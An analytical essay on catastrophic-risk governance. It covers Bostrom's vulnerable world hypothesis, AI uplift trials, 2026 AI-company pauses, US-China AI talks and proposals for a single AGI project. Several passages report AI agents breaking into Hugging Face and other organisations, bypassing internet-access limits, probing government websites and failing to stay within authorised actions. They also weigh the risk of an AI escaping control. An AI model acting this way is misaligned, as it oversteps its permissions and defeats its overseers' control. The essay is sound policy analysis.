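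People could also try to change motives. This looks most promising for Type 2a, where only a few governments may matter. A safe first strike would be much less alarming if the nuclear powers were as friendly as Finland and Sweden. Changing motives looks hopeless for the worst Type 1 cases, in which one remaining attacker is enough to cause the catastrophe. For Type 2b, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction *X* of their income, but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. Judging by how little most people give to global charity, he guesses that an *X* of less than 1% might tempt half of humanity. If people became so much more altruistic that this threshold rose from 1% to 2%, the change would prevent the disaster only if *X* was between 1% and 2%.

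Secrecy fails because it takes just one person to end it. If 500 physicists know a secret and each has a 1% chance of publishing it, the chance that nobody does is

0.99<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.7%.

Even if all 500 kept quiet, somebody else could make the same discovery later. Restricting materials has helped to keep nuclear weapons out of private hands because the crucial materials are rare, but glass and batteries are too common to restrict. Deterrence works on most people, but not on someone who is willing to die, even if the police are certain to catch them. One careful laboratory makes little difference if careless ones can do the same experiment.

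Bostrom recommends several partial measures, especially in biology, such as background checks for some laboratory staff and better tracking of key materials. But he claims that only two things would give general protection. One is preventive policing good enough to stop anybody, which he illustrates with a worldwide surveillance scheme. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. Some vulnerabilities would need both.

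He also doubts that the world could wait for a black ball to appear and then respond. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain how to misuse it the next. Governments have known about the danger of nuclear war for decades and have still agreed on only limited disarmament. These are good reasons to prepare early if the danger will come as a surprise. But if people can tell roughly which fields are dangerous, they can build specific defences for those fields, and the case for a general solution is much weaker.

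### How large is the apocalyptic residual?

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the part of the apocalyptic residual that nobody can deter. One in a million of 8 billion people is 8,000. To kill 15% of humanity, they would have to kill

1.2 billion ÷ 8,000 = 150,000 people each.

They wouldn't have to cooperate or even know of one another, but most would presumably fail or never try. If only one in a hundred succeeded, the 80 who did would each have to kill 15 million people. A weapon that can destroy a city therefore creates a Type 1 vulnerability only if it is so easy to make that a large share of the people who want to use it succeed.

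Reducing the number of such people seems an obvious thing to try, but Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk by only about 5% or 10%. The reason is that nobody knows how destructive a future technology will be. Let *R* be the number of attackers and *N* the number needed to devastate civilisation, and suppose that *N* is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude across a range of *k* orders. Halving *R* makes a difference only if *N* lies between *R*/2 and *R*. The probability of that is

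log<sub>10</sub>(2) ÷ *k* ≈ 0.30 ÷ *k*,

or 10% if the range covers three orders of magnitude and 5% if it covers six. These are percentage points. For example, let *N* be anywhere from one to a million. With 8,000 attackers, the chance of devastation is 65%, and with 4,000 it is 60%. To halve the risk itself, somebody would have to reduce the 8,000 attackers to about 90.

The result depends heavily on assuming little about *N*. If we knew that it took 5,000 attackers to destroy civilisation, cutting the number of potential attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would save it. Reducing that number is therefore hard to justify as protection against unknown technologies, but it could be very valuable against a known one.

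### Is the hypothesis plausible?

Many people in the technology world believe that the damage small groups can do is already growing. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, replied that he had yet to see a data series showing this trend for guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He added a remark by Anders Sandberg that a measure of weapons' theoretical deadliness rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but that the bomb is only about as deadly per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. A commenter pointed out that someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay the cost of building it.

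Hanson's challenge is fair against the claim that the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable. It is weaker against the hypothesis itself, because a black ball might break suddenly from the trend. In 1933, no data series on explosives would have hinted at the atomic bomb. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the bomb would never go off.

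Hanson has another objection, which I find harder to answer. He borrows the lawyers' saying that bad cases make bad law. Some extreme but unlikely scenarios can support stronger government and others can support weaker government, and nobody has a good way to weigh them against each other. He thinks anyone who looks for new benefits of governance should look just as hard for new dangers. Bostrom admits that he says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger governance, because people already know them well. He also says the hypothesis favours stronger governance roughly in proportion to its probability. He doesn't estimate that probability, so a reader who accepts his whole argument still needs an estimate.

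Nielsen thinks nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that people might ever develop. He contrasts it with a *Friendly World Hypothesis*, according to which such a catastrophic capability is extremely unlikely even if people keep governing the world as they do now. He doesn't argue that either is right, but he thinks many technology enthusiasts assume a friendly world without giving a reason.

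To show how a danger could stay hidden, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen did only basic checks on the chemistry, so this is an illustration, not proof that such planets exist. It still undermines the comforting argument that anything so destructive would already have happened by accident. Only a tiny part of what is possible happens by chance, but a person who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous part.

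He also points out that how dangerous a technology is depends on what else exists. Fire is much less of a threat to a city with fire engines and building codes. Maxwell Tabarrok's criticism in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) centres on this point. If every dangerous technology has at least one antidote, then developing more technologies at once makes it more likely that the antidote arrives in time, and developing them faster shortens the period of danger. On this view, slowing science could be the riskier choice.

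A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replied that discovering an antidote doesn't make anyone safe, because people still have to produce it and distribute it around the world. An attacker may need to succeed only once. Suppose a new weapon has a 20% chance each year of devastating civilisation, and the antidote is discovered five years after the weapon. If the antidote works immediately, civilisation survives with probability 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 33%, and doubling the speed of research raises this to 0.8<sup>2.5</sup> ≈ 57%. But if distribution takes another five years regardless of research speed, the two figures are 11% and 19%. Faster research still helps, though much less, and the calculation leaves out that it would also bring the weapon sooner.

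Tabarrok replied that he means an antidote powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger even when both arrive at the same time. The argument then works, but only with a much stronger premise. Most dangers plausibly have some remedy, but it is much less obvious that each has one that works immediately.

Tabarrok's historical argument is stronger. States and empires caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. He notes that the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and that the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of their own country's. A world government with total surveillance might therefore be more dangerous than the threats it was meant to prevent. Several commenters objected that Bostrom analyses such a government without recommending it, which is true of his conclusion. In a note, he even describes a future in which rulers with robot police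 and workers no longer need most of their subjects. But he writes in the summary at the start of his paper that general protection against Type 1 inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", so it isn't surprising that many people read it as a recommendation.

Oppression might also create more people who want to destroy the world. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković observes that Bostrom pays little attention to who belongs to this group, the "apocalyptic residual", or why. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, comes to despise humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death, and she invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the residual. More surveillance could then create more attackers, who would seem to justify still more surveillance.

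A novel is weak evidence for this, and Ćirković himself calls for more research. By the same arithmetic as for halving the residual, doubling the number of attackers would add only 5 to 10 percentage points to the risk from an unknown technology, and multiplying it by ten would add only 17 to 33. The increase would therefore have to be very large to outweigh the benefit of a surveillance system that worked. It would matter much more if the system missed many attackers.

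Ćirković also wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, so that people can leave the black balls in the urn. He compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car without knowing every part. But mechanics learn from broken cars, and researchers have no example of a civilisation destroyed by its own invention. A good map would also list the most dangerous things to build, which would put its makers in Szilard's position. Still, even a rough map could show which fields need protection first and reduce the need for the general remedies that frighten Bostrom's critics.

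### Does AI make mass harm easier?

AI could bring a Type 1 vulnerability closer by giving unskilled people expert help. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet, for tasks that stood in for the steps of more dangerous work. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the main sequence, or roughly four people and five. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

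This is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. Those models are now more than a year old, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to exist. The 153 volunteers are also a poor guide to what the most capable and determined few among 8,000 attackers could do.

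In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework.

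These findings are a reason for concern, but they don't show that a Type 1 vulnerability is near. An attacker with ample resources is more like a government or a large organisation than a lone member of the apocalyptic residual, and a very damaging cyberattack might kill far fewer than a billion people. The companies also wrote the thresholds and decided whether their own models had crossed them.

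Tests of this kind can't settle whether any possible technology is too dangerous for the world as it is governed now, because they measure how well people or models do things that are already known to work. If Nielsen is right that dangerous inventions come from a directed search, AI may matter most by speeding up that search. A trial in which novices follow known procedures would not detect this effect, and nobody would notice it until the search had found something.

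## Are companies and governments coordinating on AI?

In 2026 several AI companies stopped work that turned out to be dangerous, and the United States and China agreed to talk about the risks of AI. Neither is coordination by itself. A company has reason to halt a training run when its own system misbehaves, even if it has no competitors, and a government gives nothing up by agreeing to talk. Restraint is only good evidence that rivals can cooperate if they give something up and each holds back because the other does.

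### What companies gave up

Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) gives the reason in its title. The change roughly matches the race models, in which a leader takes the precautions that its lead allows. It also makes the pledge weakest when competition is closest. The leading developers are at most a few months apart, so the pledge's strength depends heavily on what Anthropic counts as "significant".

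OpenAI paused more work than anyone else. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The breach prompted many of the year's later pauses and proposals. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

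OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in a training run got around a limit on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press connected the pause with earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

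How much did this cost? Genewein and colleagues put the growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year. At that rate, two weeks are worth a factor of

10<sup>14/365</sup> ≈ 1.09,

so a company that stopped completely for a fortnight would fall about 9% behind where it would have been. OpenAI stopped only part of its training in August, and its other research presumably went on, so it lost less than that. Giving up a flagship release is a larger sacrifice, especially as competitors didn't wait. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after the news that OpenAI had shelved its own model.

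Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Meta delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

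These pauses are evidence against the bleakest view of the race, that developers always do better by pressing ahead, whatever the danger. But OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped after trouble with their own systems, and neither made its pause depend on what the other did. The pauses therefore don't show that the companies agreed to slow down, just as a costly recall over faulty brakes doesn't show that carmakers have agreed on how fast to release new cars. OpenAI also had reasons to stop that had little to do with the risk to humanity. It had embarrassed itself in public, and in September a US senator opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach.

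### What companies promised

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Under his proposal, AI companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them, then the industry would coordinate how fast it moved, and finally countries would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Three days later, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

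The companies therefore made firm promises only about the step that each can take alone. Coordinating the pace would make it safer for a careful developer to wait, but Altman agreed to that only in principle. Still, his promise to match Anthropic is the nearest thing to coordination in the companies' record, because one company took on an obligation after a rival had done so. Evaluators who work inside a company can learn its secrets and may delay its releases, so the promise will be a burden if both companies keep it.

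Other statements required much less of the people who made them. Signing the July letter "Pacing the Frontier" didn't oblige anyone to stop anything. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI and saying that researchers would have to leave the "default path", as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The essay is interesting because Meta had been the company least enthusiastic about a slowdown, but a change in Meta's plans would be better evidence.

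On 29 September, President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. None of the three measures limits how fast a company can develop AI. The audits might help indirectly if they showed each company that its rivals weren't skipping safety tests, but the auditors would have to share or publish their findings.

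### What competition law permits

Amodei's second step faces a legal obstacle that his first doesn't. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for six months, a court might treat this like any other deal between rivals to limit what they sell.

Safety would be a weak defence under US antitrust law if AI developers agreed to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers who justified their agreement by saying that racing is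 dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

Antitrust law still leaves companies many options. Any company may pause on its own and announce it. It may also decide independently to match what a rival has done, as Altman did, although a court could infer a secret agreement if the companies seemed to be bargaining through public statements. Competitors may usually develop common safety tests and warn one another about dangerous flaws, provided they don't use this as cover for fixing prices or release dates. They may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, and obeying such a law isn't a conspiracy. European Union law also prohibits anticompetitive agreements, but it exempts some whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition and reach consumers.

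So competition law is a serious obstacle to a private deal on the pace of AI development, but it hardly affects a pause that a government orders. Companies that want to coordinate can ask the US Department of Justice in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. A joint public request would be better evidence that they are serious than another essay, because they would have to write down what they proposed to give up.

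### The September summit

If companies need governments to set a common pace, the US and Chinese governments matter most. Their talks began modestly, with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposing to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the talks left out US limits on chip exports, and Beijing didn't immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during trade consultations.

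Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington. Their summit ended on 25 September without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Late that night, the White House released its own list of results. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that two of them concerned AI: a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

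The White House also announced that both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling it AI. Three days after the summit, the ministry's spokesman said that China was willing to continue exchanges with the United States through an intergovernmental dialogue and that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, but Washington sees the dialogue mainly as a way for two competitors to avoid accidents, while Beijing presents it as part of a worldwide system in which China would help write the rules.

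Neither government announced what would count as an incident. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It argues that the hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, and that no such shared understanding exists for AI.

The experts whom VOA interviewed had quite different thresholds in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Their suggestions give different answers even for incidents that have already happened:

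| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, an American company | alert | probably no alert |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government health data portal | no alert | probably no alert |
| An AI accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital (imaginary) | alert | alert |

Triolo pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise a government might have nothing to pass on, or might hear from another country that an AI agent had escaped and entered that country's networks.

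A well-designed communication channel between the American and Chinese governments could help in a crisis, but it would not require either side to slow its AI development. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and damages a Chinese power grid. Officials in Beijing might mistake this for an attack, and a prompt call from Washington could prevent retaliation. By making accidents less likely to start a war, the channel could even make an AI race slightly less frightening.

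### What came of the November meeting

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

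At a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication and coordination so that AI would always stay under human control. Trump called AI almost entirely positive and said the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of it, as Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

The American side announced two results the following day. Bessent said in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump told reporters that he and Xi were going to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump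 touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The military understanding is the more specific of the two, but it has no agreed text. VOA found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account includes the general aim of human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech article also raises the question of what human involvement would mean. If a general approves an operation and an AI then chooses 200 targets without asking anyone, a human was involved in launching the operation but did not decide on any of the strikes. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

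The understanding has a precedent from November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers many more kinds of operation, but "major military operation" is much harder to define than the launch of a nuclear missile. It may also require little sacrifice from either government. Few governments would want a machine to start a war without them, so each would probably have kept this rule for major operations even if the other had refused to discuss it.

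The exchange promised for November took place in a loose sense, since the presidents talked about AI before the deadline. But press reports of the summit describe no separate session of the new dialogue, no exchange of testing methods and no threshold for the incident channel. Officials may have met privately, and they could reasonably keep some details secret. As far as the public record shows, the November meeting produced two announcements and resolved none of the practical questions from September.

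Meanwhile, the competition over chips intensified. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 almost a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. Bessent also argued that keeping the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

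China's Commerce Ministry responded by warning of unspecified countermeasures, but then extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals needed for chips and military equipment. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* interprets this as Beijing keeping to its side of the trade truce for now. The suspension covers named goods and has a deadline, and the United States can see it. China could also reverse it if the truce broke down. The two governments evidently know how to make restraint conditional, but they haven't yet done so for AI development.

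### Countries outside the private room

Most governments are not part of this channel. In September, during the UN General Assembly, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. According to The Tribune, the leaders want companies to publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing and outside review. They want governments to build common standards and report serious incidents to one another. They also ask the UN to consider a body, somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could set standards, check compliance and convene states when an AI system crosses a capability threshold.

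The UN's scientific panel on AI concluded that the Hugging Face breach had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards. This adds expert support to the case for acting, but the panel can't force any state to act.

The Call is much more specific than anything the United States and China have published, and it covers the common definitions and reporting that their arrangement lacks. But promising to test frontier models demanded little of the signatories, because most of the leading developers are in countries that didn't sign. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and India all stayed out. The signatories could still apply pressure by refusing to let companies sell untested models in their markets. Doing so would test their commitment, because their own businesses might have to go without the best systems.

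### Coordination or cheap talk?

On a hopeful reading, this is the start of coordination. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic first goal was a conversation about risks. The Cold War offers some support for this view. The 1963 hotline limited no weapons, and the first treaty to limit the superpowers' long-range missiles came nine years later. Nine years would be far too long if AI develops as quickly as its makers expect, but a working channel might at least exist when the first crisis came.

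The other reading is that most of this is *cheap talk*, the game theorists' term for messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. Suppose a government is 50% sure that its rival is willing to hold back. Agreeing to a dialogue is so easy that 90% of willing rivals would do it, but so would 80% of those that intend to race. After the rival agrees, the government should be

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

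sure. In the earlier example of two governments that feared a catastrophe as much as they valued winning, each needed to be more than two-thirds sure before it held back. Now suppose that the rival shuts down a large AI data centre and lets inspectors in, which half of the willing rivals would do but only 5% of the others. The same calculation gives 91%. These percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would show the same gap between an act that both kinds of rival would perform and an act that only one kind is likely to perform.

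Nonbinding talk can help in an assurance game, but it helps much less in a prisoner's dilemma. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, suspects that the September results may be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows. He argues that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. China therefore sees a pause as locking in its disadvantage, while the United States sees it as giving up its lead.

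The governments' record on AI so far fits the second reading better. Trump and Xi have agreed to talk, but neither has given up a training run, a chip restriction or a model in return for anything the other did. The companies' record is more mixed. OpenAI made a real sacrifice when it paused, but its pauses weren't coordinated. Its promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is a small act of coordination, but OpenAI has yet to make the sacrifice it requires.

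It would be fairly clear evidence of coordination if a developer with a powerful model ready for release, and no recent incident of its own, delayed the release because a rival had agreed to delay an equivalent one. Neither empty promises nor fear of its own product can explain such a delay. Between states, the equivalent would be a text that both governments published in the same words, naming something each would stop doing. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, where they could turn "joint guardrails" into such a text.

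## Would putting the technology under one authority work?

If rival governments and companies can't agree to hold back, another way to avoid a coordination failure is to leave the decision to one party. The most complete version is a singleton, in which one top-level agency governs effectively and can stop any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a dominant AI, or even a set of worldwide norms with effective enforcement.

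Anyone whose lead gave them a decisive strategic advantage over all rivals could set up a singleton, but they wouldn't have to. States could also create one by treaty, even if none of them had a lead.

Bostrom and colleagues see such an advantage as a possible safeguard if states fail to cooperate in time. Its holder could put the dangerous technology under central control or set up a monitoring regime to intercept destructive uses.

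This is an argument for holding power in reserve, so it is more modest than it first sounds. Its weakness is that whoever holds the power also decides when the world needs stabilising.

It is also unclear whether anybody could get such an advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent attacker. It also cites analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If they are right, the leading country might become far richer than its rivals and still be unable to force a nuclear-armed rival to close an AI laboratory. Central control would then require the rivals' consent.

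### Four forms of central control

| Form | Who decides | What happens to rivals | What happens to existing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | one government | export controls and secrecy keep them out | they merge into the project or work for it as contractors |
| Leading coalition | a group of allied governments | the coalition holds them back, then offers them a share of the benefits | they keep building AI and competing |
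| Joint project with a monopoly | the member states | they can join, but nobody may build advanced AI outside | they give up advanced AI and keep narrower products |
| World authority | a body above all states | they are already inside | the authority owns or licenses them |

A national project is the easiest to set up, because one government can do it alone. In 2024, a commission urged Congress to fund one like the Manhattan Project. The president would make the final decision on how fast to go, and other countries would have no say.

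In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei described an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI for military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped its adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same offer than to keep competing. Until then the coalition would have a lead but no monopoly, and its own companies could still race one another.

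The joint project goes much further. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that only one secure facility in the world, in a neutral place such as Singapore, be allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments would order cloud-computing providers to block every other training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is far less than the leading models now need. A company like OpenAI would have to stop developing its main product, but a company that sells software for reading medical scans could carry on. Any country could join the ban and share the benefits, but only a small group of vetted researchers would work on the most advanced systems.

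*Taking control* (2023) also gives MAGIC the task of preventing others from illegally developing advanced AI. MAGIC would then both build the technology and police it, so it would have an obvious interest in finding that its competitors had broken the law.

Some proposals for a "CERN for AI" are less strict. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states run jointly. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that such a laboratory wouldn't be a monopoly by itself, and doubts that any version now feasible would be large enough to get a commanding lead. He gives the example of Intelsat, an international consortium that built a satellite communications network. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival network, Intersputnik. A joint project therefore has a monopoly only if states also agree to ban rival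 projects.

States could create a world authority by treaty, but Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes another route. If an intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. A national project could therefore become a world authority without the agreement of anyone outside that country.

Forethought tentatively prefers an international project to a UN-led one or to regulated private companies. A UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible, and a deadlock in the Security Council could paralyse it. This preference deserves only limited weight because Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work on the subject as unfinished and part of a line of research the organisation doesn't plan to continue.

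### The Baruch Plan

Governments once seriously discussed putting a dangerous technology under a world authority. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to an atomic bomb, starting with uranium mining. It would also license safe uses of atomic energy, carry out inspections and help all countries benefit. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up.

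The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the order of the steps. Under Baruch's plan, states would first agree on a full system of control, including punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The authority would then take over in stages. The United States would wait until the system was working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of the ones it had and handed over its remaining secrets. Five days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. States would ban the bomb and destroy existing bombs within three months, and would work out the controls separately.

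Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. Even if the Americans then gave up their bombs as promised, they would still know how to build new ones and the Soviets would not. The Soviet Union was secretly building its own bomb, and under Gromyko's plan the Americans would have given up theirs with no reliable way to find that out.

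In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan couldn't go ahead without Soviet agreement, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

A better order of steps might not have saved the plan. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he had little reason to trust an authority in which the United States and its allies would usually outvote him. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the negotiations. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind an earlier version of the plan, thought Baruch's demand about the veto was a mistake. It is hard to tell from this whether the two governments failed to solve an assurance game or each preferred having the bomb to any deal the other would accept.

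A joint AI project would face much the same difficulty if the leading country offered to share control only after the other had restricted its own AI development. China might see such an offer as a way of making its disadvantage permanent. The position is better than in 1946 in one respect, because the United States and China both have advanced AI companies, so each has something to give up at the same time. In 1946 only one side had the atomic bomb.

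AI is harder in another respect. Acheson's committee wanted to spread the dangerous plants across several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have warning and time to respond while it made its bombs. Somebody who seized a data centre might copy the trained model within hours and could then run it wherever they had enough chips.

### What one project would fix

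People in a single project wouldn't have to fear that a competitor would launch first. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to use this freedom to begin with models no more capable than existing ones, and to build stronger ones only after proving that these are safe. If the proof failed, MAGIC would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project choose clear measures of progress on alignment. The project could then notice early if it was off track and halt before a catastrophe. A company in a close race could take the same measurements but would be much more reluctant to act on them.

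A single project might also mean fewer AIs that could go wrong. Suppose that five independent projects each have a 5% chance of building an AI that escapes control. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 23%.

If one such AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, a single project is much safer, with a 5% risk. But if well-behaved AIs could contain a rogue one, a catastrophe would happen only if all five projects failed. The chance of that is 0.05<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 in 10 million, so a single project would be far more dangerous. Real projects copy one another's methods and would often fail for the same reasons, which would move the five-project risk closer to 5% in both cases. How much central control helps with this danger therefore depends on whether AIs could stop one another, which nobody knows.

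Centralizing development would not clearly improve security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and probably more government help. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that it would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps earlier, and that a government could instead require strong security from several companies. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that secrets can be kept, because the US military hid its nature from 1942 to 1946 although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The military kept the secret from most Americans, but Stalin learned it from spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos. The Manhattan Project is therefore an example of failure for an AI project that has to keep its models from rival governments.

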